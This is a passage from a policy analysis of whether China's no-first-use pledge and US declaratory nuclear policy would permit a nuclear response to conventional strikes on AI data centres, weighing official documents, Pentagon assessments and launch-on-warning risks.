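China's April 2013 defence white paper did not mention no first use. Acton (2013), in *Is China Changing Its Position on Nuclear Weapons?*, argued that this "introduces ambiguity", because the white paper endorsed nuclear use in response to a nuclear attack without ruling out other uses. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, reviews Acton's other evidence. Xi Jinping had not mentioned the pledge in a December 2012 speech to the missile force, and official wording had changed from saying that China "is adhering" to the policy to saying that it "has adhered" to it.

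Yao Yunzhu, a major general at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, replied within days. She said the new paper had a different format from earlier ones, so restating nuclear policy was outside its scope. The paper still described the missile force's nuclear role as deterring nuclear attack and carrying out nuclear counterattacks, which is what no first use would require.

Later white papers supported Yao. Zhao's *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015) reported that the government reaffirmed the pledge in its next defence white paper. FAS's *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control* found that the nuclear passages of the 2019 paper largely repeated those of 2015. The 2025 paper also contains the pledge, so the 2013 omission is now weak evidence of a hidden exception. But Chinese officials know how closely foreigners read these documents,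 and Cheng thinks they would probably mean something by leaving the pledge out again.

### A textbook on nuclear threats

*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 military textbook, is harder to dismiss. The Second Artillery was then the name of China's missile force. According to Cheng, the textbook lists situations that might justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", including conventional attacks on nuclear and energy infrastructure, political and economic centres, and large cities, as well as an invasion or a threat to the regime.

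The passage describes a nuclear threat that China would make if an enemy with superior conventional forces were bombing such targets. China would warn that continuing could bring a nuclear response, in the hope that the enemy would stop. The textbook also reaffirms no first use and tells officers to follow the directions of the highest command. Commentators sometimes shorten the passage to "adjusting the nuclear threshold", which sounds like a plan to fire rather than a threat.

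China could threaten the United States with nuclear weapons over a bombing campaign without breaking its pledge as written, provided it did not carry out the threat. It promises non-nuclear states that it will neither use nor threaten to use nuclear weapons against them, but its promise to nuclear powers covers only use. After such a threat, however, China could no longer claim, as it does in its 2025 white paper, that it has never used nuclear weapons to threaten other countries.

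Gregory Kulacki, who translated part of the textbook for the Union of Concerned Scientists, interprets the passage as a bluff to deter conventional attack. His reading fits the text, which recommends threats while keeping the pledge. Kulacki also warns that military textbooks do not necessarily reflect the views of China's leaders, and this one is more than twenty years old. Even a bluff could be dangerous, because if the attacker recognised it and kept bombing, Chinese leaders would have to choose between backing down in public and breaking the pledge.

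### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

Another reported exception depends on what counts as a nuclear attack. Kristensen reports that some Chinese officials privately insist they would regard a conventional attack on China's nuclear forces as a nuclear attack, in which case the pledge would not rule out a nuclear response. He adds that the published policy contains no such condition.

If an enemy could destroy China's missiles with conventional weapons, it could remove China's ability to retaliate without using a nuclear weapon. If China waited for a nuclear attack before launching, it might have no missiles left. Yao has acknowledged that this worry, along with American missile defences, is one reason some Chinese oppose the pledge.

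According to Cheng, some of those critics go much further and argue that attacks on critical infrastructure, or attacks that pose an "enormous threat", should justify using nuclear weapons first. This argument matters most for AI data centres, because a large one could well count as critical infrastructure. But Pan Zhenqiang, a retired major general who supports the pledge, describes those who would abandon it as a minority, and no official document adopts their position.

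The evidence for the narrower exception is also weak, because it rests on anonymous remarks from more than fifteen years ago. This exception is still the most believable of those reported, since any nuclear power would have strong reasons to protect its ability to retaliate. It would not cover an ordinary commercial data centre, but it might cover one that serves nuclear forces.

### Territory that China regards as its own

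In its annual reports on China's military in the early 2010s, the Pentagon said it was unclear whether China would count a nuclear strike on territory it considers its own as first use. The obvious case is Taiwan, which Beijing regards as a Chinese province. A lawyer might argue that the pledge does not apply there because it concerns relations with other states.

The published pledge has no geographical limit, and Cheng cites Chinese writers who firmly deny that China would abandon it in a war over Taiwan. Using nuclear weapons there would also kill people whom Beijing claims as its own citizens. Even if this exception exists, it depends on where a Chinese weapon would land. If the United States bombed a data centre in Inner Mongolia, China's targets would be American ships, bases or soil, which the exception would not cover.

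In July 2005 Zhu Chenghu, a Chinese major general, told foreign journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if American missiles and guided munitions hit Chinese territory. Taken literally, this would cover a single missile strike on one data centre. Officials said that Zhu was giving a personal view. According to a Pentagon report cited in FAS's *Chinese Military Power*, China's leaders that year assured Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, that the no-first-use policy "will not change".

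Most analysts who take a Taiwan exception seriously are thinking of the regime's survival. A project by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that a crisis over the island could under specific circumstances become a near-existential threat to Xi's rule and might provoke nuclear first use. Cheng also thinks that China's leaders would probably consider abandoning the pledge if they faced an existential threat. Both are predictions about how leaders would act under extreme pressure. A strike on data centres would matter here mainly if China were already losing a war.

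### What the Pentagon says now

In its 2022 report on China's military, the Pentagon judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike in response to a non-nuclear attack that threatened its nuclear forces or their command and control, or one that "approximates the strategic effects of a nuclear strike" (quoted in Schneider, 2024, *The Chinese Nuclear Threat*). It added that Beijing would probably consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat gravely threatened China's survival.

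The latest edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), came out on 23 December 2025. Its section on nuclear deterrence no longer contains the sentence about strategic effects. Instead, it says that Beijing probably wants its nuclear weapons "to more broadly deter and limit adversary military involvement in a conventional conflict". It adds that China keeps reaffirming no first use "despite seeking to deter non-nuclear military actions with its nuclear forces".

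In 2022 the Pentagon described attacks that might lead China to use nuclear weapons, whereas in 2025 it described what China hopes to discourage by having them. A government can benefit from an enemy's fear of its arsenal without intending to use it first, so the 2025 wording is weaker evidence that China would break its pledge. It also covers much more, because "non-nuclear military actions" could include a raid on a single data centre.

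The omission from the 2025 report, like the one from the Chinese paper of 2013, does not establish a retraction. The Pentagon does not explain the change, and the report covers nuclear matters only briefly. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) criticises this coverage as "minimal" and accuses the department of understating the build-up.

The Pentagon does not publish its evidence for either judgement, but some Chinese military writing resembles the older one. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence*, a 2023 study by the American research organisation CNA, reports that recent Chinese authors argue that some non-nuclear weapons can have strategic effects. Such weapons might undermine an enemy's nuclear deterrent or do damage "as devastating as a nuclear strike". The Pentagon used almost the same two categories. However, an author can believe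 that a conventional attack might do as much harm as a nuclear one without wanting China to answer it with nuclear weapons.

Beijing rejects the American interpretation. When the Pentagon published its 2023 report, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China had honoured its pledge, according to the South China Morning Post's *China sees Russia partnership as crucial to its great-power ambitions*. That is true, but the American claim is about what China might do in a future war.

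### Testing the two strikes

The table sets the limited and nationwide strikes against the pledge and each reported exception. It assumes that the sites are ordinary commercial ones.

| Reading | Limited strike | Nationwide strike |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge as written | Excludes nuclear use | Excludes nuclear use |
| The 2013 omission | No exception stated | No exception stated |
| The 2004 textbook | Weak grounds for a nuclear threat | Good grounds for a threat, but not for use |
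| Attacks on nuclear forces count as nuclear | Does not apply | Applies only if the forces lose power or communications |
| Nuclear use on China's own claimed territory | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| The Pentagon's 2022 wording | Effects far too small | Arguable |
| A threat to the regime's survival | Does not apply | Possible as part of a wider war |

Only Zhu's disowned remark would clearly allow a nuclear response to a limited strike. China also has many other ways to respond, including a large conventional missile force. Even Hu Xijin, who wants retaliation on American soil, proposes conventional warheads. An attacker could be fairly confident that destroying two commercial data centres would not lead China to use nuclear weapons deliberately, though it should expect conventional missile strikes in return.

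The nationwide strike is harder to judge because "strategic effects" could mean several things. If the term means deaths, a strike on server halls cannot come close to a nuclear attack unless it sets off some further disaster. An attacker who hit 100 sites and killed 100 people at each would kill 10,000, whereas one large nuclear weapon over a big city could kill hundreds of thousands.

An attack on the power supply could cause one. Destroying only the substations beside the data centres would leave most households with electricity, but destroying the power stations and main transmission lines could cause hospitals, water pumps and food storage over a wide area to fail for weeks. An attack on that scale would also fit the textbook's references to energy infrastructure and economic centres. As with the Russian doctrine, much of the nuclear risk comes from damage to the data centres' surroundings.

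A Chinese leader who shared the view of superintelligence held by Hendrycks and his co-authors might also see the loss of China's compute as a strategic defeat as serious as a nuclear strike. That reading stretches the Pentagon's phrase a long way, because the harm would depend on whether a rival then built superintelligence, but it might still influence his decision. The pledge would forbid him to use nuclear weapons on that basis, but outsiders cannot check beforehand how much weight he would give the pledge.

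### Launch on warning

The exceptions described so far all involve a deliberate choice to use nuclear weapons first. China could also use them first by mistake, if its commanders thought a conventional raid was a nuclear attack.

For most of its nuclear history, China planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards. The Pentagon believes China is now working towards what Chinese sources call "early warning counterstrike", a version of launch on warning. The purpose is to save missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy can locate by satellite.

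Infrared satellites would detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust first. According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre receives the alert within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the missile's approach from thousands of kilometres away. If the leadership decides to launch, the crews fire.

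To these sensors, a conventional ballistic missile looks much like a nuclear one because it gives off similar heat and follows a similar path. A ballistic missile fired from 3,000 km away lands after roughly 15 minutes. If the alert takes four minutes, about 11 remain to confirm the attack, decide on a response and launch. Kristensen, whom Cheng cites, estimates that the leadership would have only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

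China is unlikely to mistake a limited strike for an attempt to disarm it. It has built about 320 new silos and also has mobile launchers and submarines, so an enemy trying to disarm it would send hundreds of warheads. Chinese commanders would know that three missiles could not destroy these forces. Several hundred missiles flying inland at once, as in a nationwide strike, would look far more like a disarming attack. Their targets might not make the purpose clear, because one of the three new silo fields is near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, the same region as Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

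A strike with cruise missiles and stealth bombers would produce fewer warnings that China could mistake for a nuclear attack, because the sensors that the Pentagon describes are designed to detect ballistic missiles. But an attacker sending bombers deep into China would probably attack radars and communications first so that the bombers could get through. Chinese commanders might then be unable to see what was coming, as they would also expect at the start of a nuclear attack.

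If China's leaders launched in error, they would believe that the enemy had struck first with nuclear weapons and that they were keeping the pledge, but China would have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Keeping the pledge depends on knowing whether an attack is nuclear, and launch on warning requires leaders to decide before they can be certain.

### Whether China has adopted it

The Chinese government has not confirmed any of this. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the white paper's words about early warning and rapid response do not confirm the American claim. A country could want these capabilities just to move its mobile launchers out of danger.

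Niu also reports that Chinese experts consider launch on warning less likely than before. At a meeting with American counterparts in Shanghai in March 2024, they argued that it appeals to countries with small arsenals, which fear losing everything in a first strike, and that a larger arsenal allows China to wait before retaliating. The scholar Wu Riqiang adds that China's command system is highly centralised and geared towards preventing mistaken launches.

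The argument makes sense, but China's recent missile deployments and tests are evidence against it. The Pentagon thinks that China has put missiles in more than 100 of its new silos, and reports that in December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as an early warning counterstrike would require. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) says the Pentagon had observed a similar test in September 2023. China is probably at least giving itself the option of such a counterstrike, and Cheng reaches much the same conclusion.

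The danger of the option depends on choices that China has not disclosed. Leaders could require both satellites and radars to detect an attack before anyone considered a launch, or wait for a confirmed nuclear explosion unless the raid was enormous. They could keep the decision in Beijing or delegate some authority to commanders, who Wu warns might act on incomplete information. An attacker planning a nationwide strike would not know which rules were in force.

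### How far to trust the pledge

China's record is a good reason to believe its pledge. Its leaders have kept it for 62 years, through a border conflict with the Soviet Union in 1969 and several crises over Taiwan. Niu argues that by promoting no first use at the United Nations and among the nuclear powers, Beijing "has tied itself tight" to the policy and given itself more to lose by abandoning it. If China used nuclear weapons in response to the loss of data centres, it would destroy a reputation built over decades, in front of the developing countries whose support it seeks.

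China's military training also supports the pledge. Cheng cites research by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment showing that the missile force begins its launch exercises on the assumption that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, with crews working in simulated radiation. The crews may still be able to fire first, but a force that expected to do so would presumably practise it.

First use would also be a poor military choice for China. The United States has a far larger arsenal and could retaliate with most of it. Song Minghang, a Chinese master's student whose thesis Cheng discusses, analysed a Chinese first strike on the United States and found that missile defences would stop all but a few of the warheads. Song concluded that China should keep the pledge for practical reasons. Other supporters of the pledge point to Russia, which dropped the Soviet Union's no-first-use pledge in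 1993 and still failed to stop NATO from expanding.

The main reason to doubt the pledge is China's nuclear build-up. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and has 620 today, close to the estimate of 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said that China might match the American arsenal within four or five years. Some US officials conclude that China is preparing to fight a limited nuclear war or to coerce its neighbours.

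Zhang has a less alarming explanation for the build-up. China built its earlier force mainly to strike back at Soviet cities, and it could barely reach the United States. The United States then became China's main adversary, with precise weapons that might destroy Chinese missiles on the ground and defences that might stop any that survived. China therefore needed more missiles just to be sure it could retaliate. On this account, the build-up supports no first use, because a country that expects its weapons to survive an attack has less need to fire early.

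This explains the silos and the submarines better than it explains the smaller weapons. The Pentagon believes that China is probably developing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. It describes them as intended for limited counterstrikes, which the pledge allows. But a leader with small, accurate weapons could also consider using one first, against a distant base, and hope that the war stopped there. When China had only a few large warheads, using one first would have been close to suicide, so China gave up very little by pledging not to.

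China used to store its warheads apart from its missiles, so preparations for a first strike would have been visible. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2024 that about 24 warheads were on missiles, and the Pentagon says that part of the missile force now stays on higher alert. These changes would help China retaliate quickly, but they also remove some of the physical evidence that made the pledge easier to believe. Mount (2024), an American nuclear policy specialist, thinks China's nuclear expansion raises legitimate questions about whether Beijing will keep the pledge, adjust its meaning or go on backing it with restrained practices.

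Zhang writes that after the border clashes of 1969, when the pledge was five years old, the Chinese military proposed tactical nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion. The proposal shows that Chinese officers looked to nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack by a stronger army, and a similar idea appears in the later textbook. It does not show that Mao would have broken the pledge.

For a limited strike, the reasons to believe the pledge are much stronger than the reasons to doubt it, because China would gain little from breaking it and would have good conventional alternatives. A nationwide strike would test the pledge in a way it has never been tested, since no nuclear power has carried out a sustained bombing campaign against China since 1964. The two governments also understand each other poorly, and Zhao (2026) argues in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* that widening gaps in perception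 increasingly shape their nuclear relationship. If China did decide to lower its threshold during a war, Cheng expects outsiders would probably learn of it only after the fighting had begun, when an attacker might already have launched its missiles.

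## US policy on extreme circumstances and vital interests

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and its published policy leaves room for a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which sets out the Biden administration's nuclear policy, states that the country "would only consider the use of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances", and only to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The 2010 and 2018 reviews also contain both conditions. None of the three reviews defines them, so anyone applying them to data centres has to rely on the examples and explanations that officials have added.

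### The wording from 2010 to 2024

The Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review included the sentence about extreme circumstances. It also allowed for a narrow range of cases in which nuclear weapons might deter a conventional, chemical or biological attack, but gave no examples of targets for such an attack.

In 2018 the first Trump administration kept Obama's sentence on extreme circumstances and added two more, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* quotes. Extreme circumstances "could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". These included attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies and partners, and attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The administration wrote that the list was not complete.

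A commentary from NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, quotes someone involved in the 2018 review who played down the change as one added sentence. The commentary argues that the 2010 and 2018 documents differ dramatically in what counts as extreme circumstances. At the launch, Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defense, called the addition a clarification of long-standing policy, according to the Department of Defense's *News Briefing on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018). He was right that the 2010 text already allowed for a nuclear response to some conventional attacks by Russia or China. But the 2018 text named civilian infrastructure, which gave those countries new information about which attacks American officials had in mind.

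In 2022 the Biden administration replaced the examples with the phrase "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", which it deliberately left undefined. Richard Johnson, a Pentagon official, confirmed that the review contains no definition or examples of such attacks and said the bar for nuclear use in response was very high (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden’s Shift on Nuclear Policy*).

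The 2022 review informed new guidance on nuclear employment, which the Pentagon described in a public report in November 2024. Employment guidance sets out what the armed forces should plan for. Liang (2026), in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, quotes the report's instruction to "continuously evaluate whether adjustments should be made" to the nuclear force. That instruction is about which weapons the country should have, so it does not help to decide which attacks could justify using them.

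### The 2018 and 2022 texts side by side

| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the attacks | Significant non-nuclear strategic attacks | A narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks |
| Examples | Attacks on civilian population or infrastructure, and on nuclear forces, their command or their warning systems | None |
| Main role of nuclear weapons | Deterring nuclear attack is the highest priority, but deterring non-nuclear attack is also a role | The "fundamental role" is to deter nuclear attack |
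| Hedging against an uncertain future | A formal role | No longer a role |

Data centres are infrastructure in the ordinary sense of the word, and most are civilian. The 2018 text therefore covers them as a type of target, as it does bridges and sewage works. An attack on any of these would still have to be "significant" and "strategic". Even then, the wording is only that extreme circumstances "could" include it.

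The 2022 text refers only to the consequences of an attack, not to its target. This makes it sound more restrictive, and Johnson's comments suggest that the administration wanted it to be. But a foreign planner can learn less from it than from the 2018 list, which showed that American officials had thought about attacks on infrastructure. With the 2022 phrase, the planner would have to guess what counts as a high consequence.

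The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review identifies one extreme circumstance, a "near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear-armed states". If China bombed American data centres while the United States was already fighting Russia, the two conflicts would meet that condition, however little damage the bombs did. A president would still have to decide that vital interests were at stake and that nuclear weapons were a sensible way to defend them.

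### Why the government rejected no first use and sole purpose

The first Trump administration rejected sole purpose. It wrote in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) that deterring nuclear attack "is not the sole purpose of nuclear weapons", and that they also had to deter non-nuclear attack and reassure allies.

Biden had argued for sole purpose himself. In January 2017, days before he left office as vice president, he said that he and Obama believed the country had made enough progress to adopt it. Five years later, his administration considered both sole purpose and no first use and concluded that either would create "an unacceptable level of risk". It cited rivals' non-nuclear weapons, to which some allies were especially vulnerable.

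Allies in Europe and Asia had pressed this point in months of consultations. Many feared that Russia or China might launch a devastating conventional attack if the United States said its nuclear weapons were only for nuclear wars. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official who advises the disarmament group Global Zero, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these concerns outweighed the debate about "whether threatening first use was credible or necessary". The administration kept sole purpose as a long-term goal.

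In both decisions, American officials kept first use open because of what an enemy might do with non-nuclear weapons. A nationwide strike, with massed missiles hitting the country's largest industrial sites, is a reasonable example. The Chinese pledge rules out a nuclear reply to such an attack and the Russian decree leaves the question open to argument, but American officials considered attacks of this general kind and chose to keep that option.

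US policy also covers allies and partners, so a strike on a large AI site in Japan could raise the same questions as one in Texas. It is less clear how the policy applies to American-owned sites in partner countries, such as the Amazon data centres that Iran hit in the Gulf.

### Who the American assurance protects

The United States promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear-weapon states that belong to the NPT and meet their non-proliferation obligations. The promise does not cover Russia and China, which belong to the treaty as nuclear-weapon states. For all states the promise does not cover, the Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that nuclear weapons may still help to deter attacks that have "strategic effect".

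The attacker's identity can therefore matter more than the damage. The assurance would rule out a nuclear reply if Brazil destroyed every large data centre in the United States with conventional missiles while meeting its treaty obligations, but not if China did the same. The text does not specify who judges whether a state is complying, so Washington would presumably decide.

The published American assurance is stricter than Russia's in one respect, because it has no exception for a non-nuclear state that attacks together with a nuclear one. However, the first Trump administration reserved the right in 2018 to adjust the assurance if non-nuclear strategic weapons developed and spread, which is similar to Britain's reservation about emerging technologies. The 2022 US declaratory policy omits the 2018 reservation.

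### What is in force in December 2026

The second Trump administration has not published a posture review. Senator Deb Fischer asked Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, about this at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 3 March 2026 (*To Receive an Update on the National Defense Strategy*, 2026). Colby said he did not plan a formal review, and that "the declaratory policy and so forth from the first Trump term was very good". He promised a deeper classified review instead. Two weeks later another Pentagon official, Robert Kadlec, told a House subcommittee that this "nuclear strategy review" was under way and would look at the forces needed against Russia and China together.

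Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, discussed the review in Omaha on 5 August. Colby said he had no change in policy to announce and that the Pentagon would not publicly release the review, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Correll said the United States had not changed its declaratory policy. The review was still under way when International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Moves to Give Trump More Nuclear Options* (2026) appeared on 2 October, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced its completion since.

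That silence is weak evidence that the review is unfinished, because Colby intends to keep the review secret. Congress should learn of any changes to the employment guidance, since the law requires the executive to send it a summary 60 days before they take effect (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). But the public might not hear about that summary.

A secret document can change war plans but not declaratory policy, so the policy in force in December 2026 is the one that existed before the review began. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), Colby and Correll reaffirmed in Omaha that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons first, in an emergency, in response to a non-nuclear strategic attack.

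It is less clear which version of the wording they meant. The 2022 review is the latest published, but Colby praised the policy of Trump's first term, which was set out in the 2018 review. Both reviews contain the language on extreme circumstances and vital interests and the same basic assurance, but only the 2018 review names civilian infrastructure as an example. A cautious planner in Moscow or Beijing would assume that the 2018 list still applied.

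### More regional options

The review could affect how a president responds to an attack that meets the declared conditions, although it does not change the conditions themselves. Colby wants "rationally employable, limited options", which probably means more tactical nuclear weapons, with shorter ranges and smaller yields. He argues that a president who has only large strategic weapons may refuse to use them, because the catastrophe would be out of proportion to the dispute.

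On Colby's reasoning, a rival has little reason to fear an all-out nuclear attack in return for destroying some data centres. It might take more seriously the threat of one small nuclear weapon used against the air base that launched the raid. The new options would therefore make nuclear retaliation for an attack on data centres somewhat more believable, and probably somewhat more likely.

Correll, by contrast, says that more varied forces would discourage other countries from using their own regional nuclear weapons, and describes the aim as deterrence "first and foremost". Kadlec likewise wrote in March that the arsenal's role towards China was to deter it from escalating to nuclear use or using nuclear threats to get its way. Neither statement suggests that the Pentagon wants the new weapons to retaliate for damage to infrastructure. The Arms Control Association warns, however, that the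 approach offers "cheaper deterrence at greater risk of uncontrolled escalation", because nobody knows whether a nuclear exchange would stay limited.

Colby's earlier writing gives some grounds for that concern. In 2022, when he was out of government, he recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on targets that the Chinese government values, ideally ones whose loss would also weaken its current or future ability to wage war. He and a co-author included China's defence industry among these targets. A data centre that trained military AI would fit that description fairly well, although Colby was writing about a war over Taiwan and does not seem to have had AI in mind.

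A president who wanted a limited nuclear response in December 2026 would have some choices already in the arsenal, including the B61-12 bomb and the lower-yield W76-2 submarine missile warhead. Any new weapons are some years away. The Navy plans to field a nuclear-armed cruise missile at sea by 2032, according to Liang, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has recommended other new weapons.

### The legal status of AI data centres

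The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. In 2013 a presidential directive divided critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including information technology, communications and energy. A large cloud or AI campus would naturally belong to the information technology sector.

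That status has little bearing on nuclear policy. The directive was meant to organise how federal agencies and private owners protect critical infrastructure. Its sectors also include commercial facilities such as shopping centres and sports stadiums, and no one expects the United States to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on a stadium. The status is evidence that a data centre matters to the country, but it does not show that an attack on one would be an extreme circumstance.

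Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy comes closer to the wording of the nuclear policy. It lists world leadership in technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, as one of the country's core, vital interests. If an enemy destroyed most of the computing power behind American leadership in AI, an official could argue that the attack threatened a vital interest, which is one of the two conditions for considering nuclear use.

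The argument has some force for a nationwide strike but much less for the loss of a single campus, because the country could lose any one data centre and still lead in AI. The strategy also covers foreign policy in general and does not threaten nuclear use to protect the vital interests it lists. Those interests include a reasonably stable Western Hemisphere, yet the United States has not been prepared to use nuclear weapons whenever a government there fell.

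### Testing the limited strike

Suppose a Chinese submarine fired conventional cruise missiles at Stargate Abilene and Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Together the two sites have 1,861 MW of IT power, about 12% of the total that Epoch AI tracks. The missiles might kill a few dozen people, or many hundreds if they hit while builders were at work.

The 2018 text would not rule out a nuclear response. China is outside the assurance, the sites are civilian infrastructure, and a foreign attack on the American mainland would certainly affect vital interests. It is much harder to call the attack "strategic". John Rood, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said at the 2018 briefing that officials would look at the context and at whether an attack "imposed substantial impacts to our infrastructure, to our people". Losing an eighth of tracked AI capacity would do harm, but most of the economy would carry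 on as before. Under the 2022 text, the administration would also have to place the attack within a "narrow range" of high-consequence cases, and damage to two campuses does not obviously qualify.

A nuclear response would be very unlikely under either text. The United States has the world's most powerful conventional forces and could sink the submarine, bomb its base or hit data centres in China. The 2018 review also distinguished between conventional and nuclear attacks. It told potential adversaries that "we will defeat non-nuclear strategic attacks", and in that passage warned of "unacceptable consequences" only for nuclear escalation.

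The closest American precedent in scale is the attack of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people and destroyed a large part of New York's financial district. The United States responded by invading Afghanistan with conventional forces. The comparison is imperfect because al-Qaeda had no cities for the United States to threaten. But China could retaliate against American cities, which would give a president one more reason to avoid nuclear weapons.

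An attacker could be fairly confident of this in advance if it struck in peacetime and stopped after two sites, but it should be much less confident about the war that followed. US conventional strikes in response might hit bases that also house Chinese nuclear missiles, and the danger of nuclear use would then come from how Chinese leaders interpreted those strikes.

### What would make a nationwide strike "strategic"

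American officials have never published a figure for how much damage would make an attack strategic. Damage could be measured in at least four ways: deaths, economic loss, lost military capability and lost technological lead. The earlier figures for data centres allow rough estimates of all but lost military capability.

A strike that destroyed four-fifths of the IT power in Epoch AI's data would remove about 12.6 GW at up to 73 sites. If 200 people were present at each of the 73 sites and between a tenth and a half of them died, the strike would kill about 1,500 to 7,300 people. The backers of Stargate, a project led by OpenAI, announced a plan to spend $500 billion on 10 GW, and at that rate 12.6 GW would cost about $630 billion. The effect on the technological lead can be estimated from the share of compute lost. Epoch AI's sites held 44% of the world's AI compute in September, so if compute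 were lost in proportion to power, the strike would destroy about 35% of the world's total.

| Measure | Rough size | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at the sites | 1,460 to 7,300 | Nearly 3,000 on 11 September 2001 |
| Cost of replacement | $630 billion | Hurricane Katrina, about $200 billion in today's money |
| Share of the world's AI compute lost | 35% | Two sites from the limited strike, about 5% |

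These numbers are only good enough to compare orders of magnitude. A few of the tracked sites are outside the United States, and many older ones cost less per gigawatt than Stargate. But the toll could be much higher at a campus with several thousand builders, and replacement costs exclude customers' losses while the services are down.

Deaths alone would make a weak case for nuclear use, as they would in China. An attack that killed thousands would be among the deadliest in American history, but a president who considered only the lives already lost would find a nuclear response grossly disproportionate.

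The economic case is stronger. A loss of $630 billion is about 2% of annual US economic output, and it would fall on a few companies whose shares make up a large part of Americans' savings. Banks, hospitals and government offices that use these companies' cloud services might also stop working. Still, rich countries have survived larger shocks, and the covid pandemic cost the United States far more without threatening its existence.

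The effect on military capability is harder to estimate from outside. Armed forces that relied on AI data centres to process intelligence, plan logistics or defend networks would fight less well without them, possibly during a war with the attacker, though the loss would not immediately ground any aircraft. If the sites also helped to run nuclear forces, the 2018 text would cover them under a separate example, and the case for calling the attack strategic would no longer depend on the loss of computing power.

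The lost lead would matter most to American leaders who shared Hendrycks and colleagues' view of superintelligence and feared that China would now develop it first. In the 2018 review, the Department of Defense recognised a version of this danger, writing that technological breakthroughs might leave US nuclear forces or their command and control "highly vulnerable to attack". But the department gave this as a reason to keep the arsenal flexible, not as a reason to use it.

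How much of its lead the country would lose also depends on how quickly it could rebuild. Much of the world's AI compute would survive the strike, and the industry has been growing so fast that chip factories might replace the destroyed hardware within a year or two. But most of the best factories are in Taiwan, so the setback would last much longer if the strike came during a war over the island.

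None of these measures alone clearly shows that a nationwide strike would be strategic, but together with attacks on the power supply they make a serious case that it would. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave damage to the power grid as its example of what the 2018 wording might cover, and blackouts could kill more people than the missiles. The 2018 text names infrastructure, and the officials who wrote the 2022 text had damage from non-nuclear attacks in mind, so the American texts permit a nuclear reply to a nationwide strike more clearly than Russia's decree permits one on grounds of sovereignty.

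The United States might not use nuclear weapons even if a strike on data centres met its declared conditions. The Pentagon's stated aim in a nuclear conflict is to end it at the lowest possible level of damage, and a first nuclear strike on Russia or China would invite retaliation far worse than the loss of every data centre in the country. A president would probably start with a very large conventional response. Nuclear use would become much more likely if the attacks continued, if nuclear forces came under threat, or if the United States was losing the wider war.

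If the attacker used intercontinental missiles, as in Hu Xijin's plan, their flight would also be dangerous because sensors could not distinguish them from nuclear-armed missiles. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that the United States can launch its nuclear forces while under attack but does not rely on doing so, because enough of them would survive a first strike. A US president therefore has more reason to wait than a Chinese leader whose silos might not survive. But the president would not be obliged to wait, and an attacker launching dozens of such missiles would be relying on the president to do so.

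### The case for ambiguity

Supporters of the current wording do not want the government to settle these questions in public. Rood told reporters in 2018 that American policy had long been to "maintain some ambiguity" about when a non-nuclear attack might bring a nuclear response. The Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026) recommends keeping both that ambiguity and the option of first use.

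Data centres show why a general phrase can be useful. When Obama's officials wrote the 2010 review, nobody would have thought to list AI campuses among the country's most valuable targets, but the wording about extreme circumstances and vital interests could cover them without an announcement or a new doctrine. A closed list would have been out of date within a few years, and an enemy could have searched it for valuable targets that Washington had forgotten.

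Ambiguity can also deter when nuclear retaliation is unlikely. A planner might see only a 1% chance that a nationwide strike would bring a nuclear reply, but expect such a reply to kill ten million people. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, which is a lot to risk to delay a rival's AI project. If the United States adopted a sole-purpose policy and the planner believed it, the planner would no longer count this expected loss.

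Declaring specific data centres to be vital interests would also have drawbacks. A government that named its ten largest would suggest that the others were acceptable targets. It would also have to decide how to respond when somebody sabotaged one of the ten.

### The case against it

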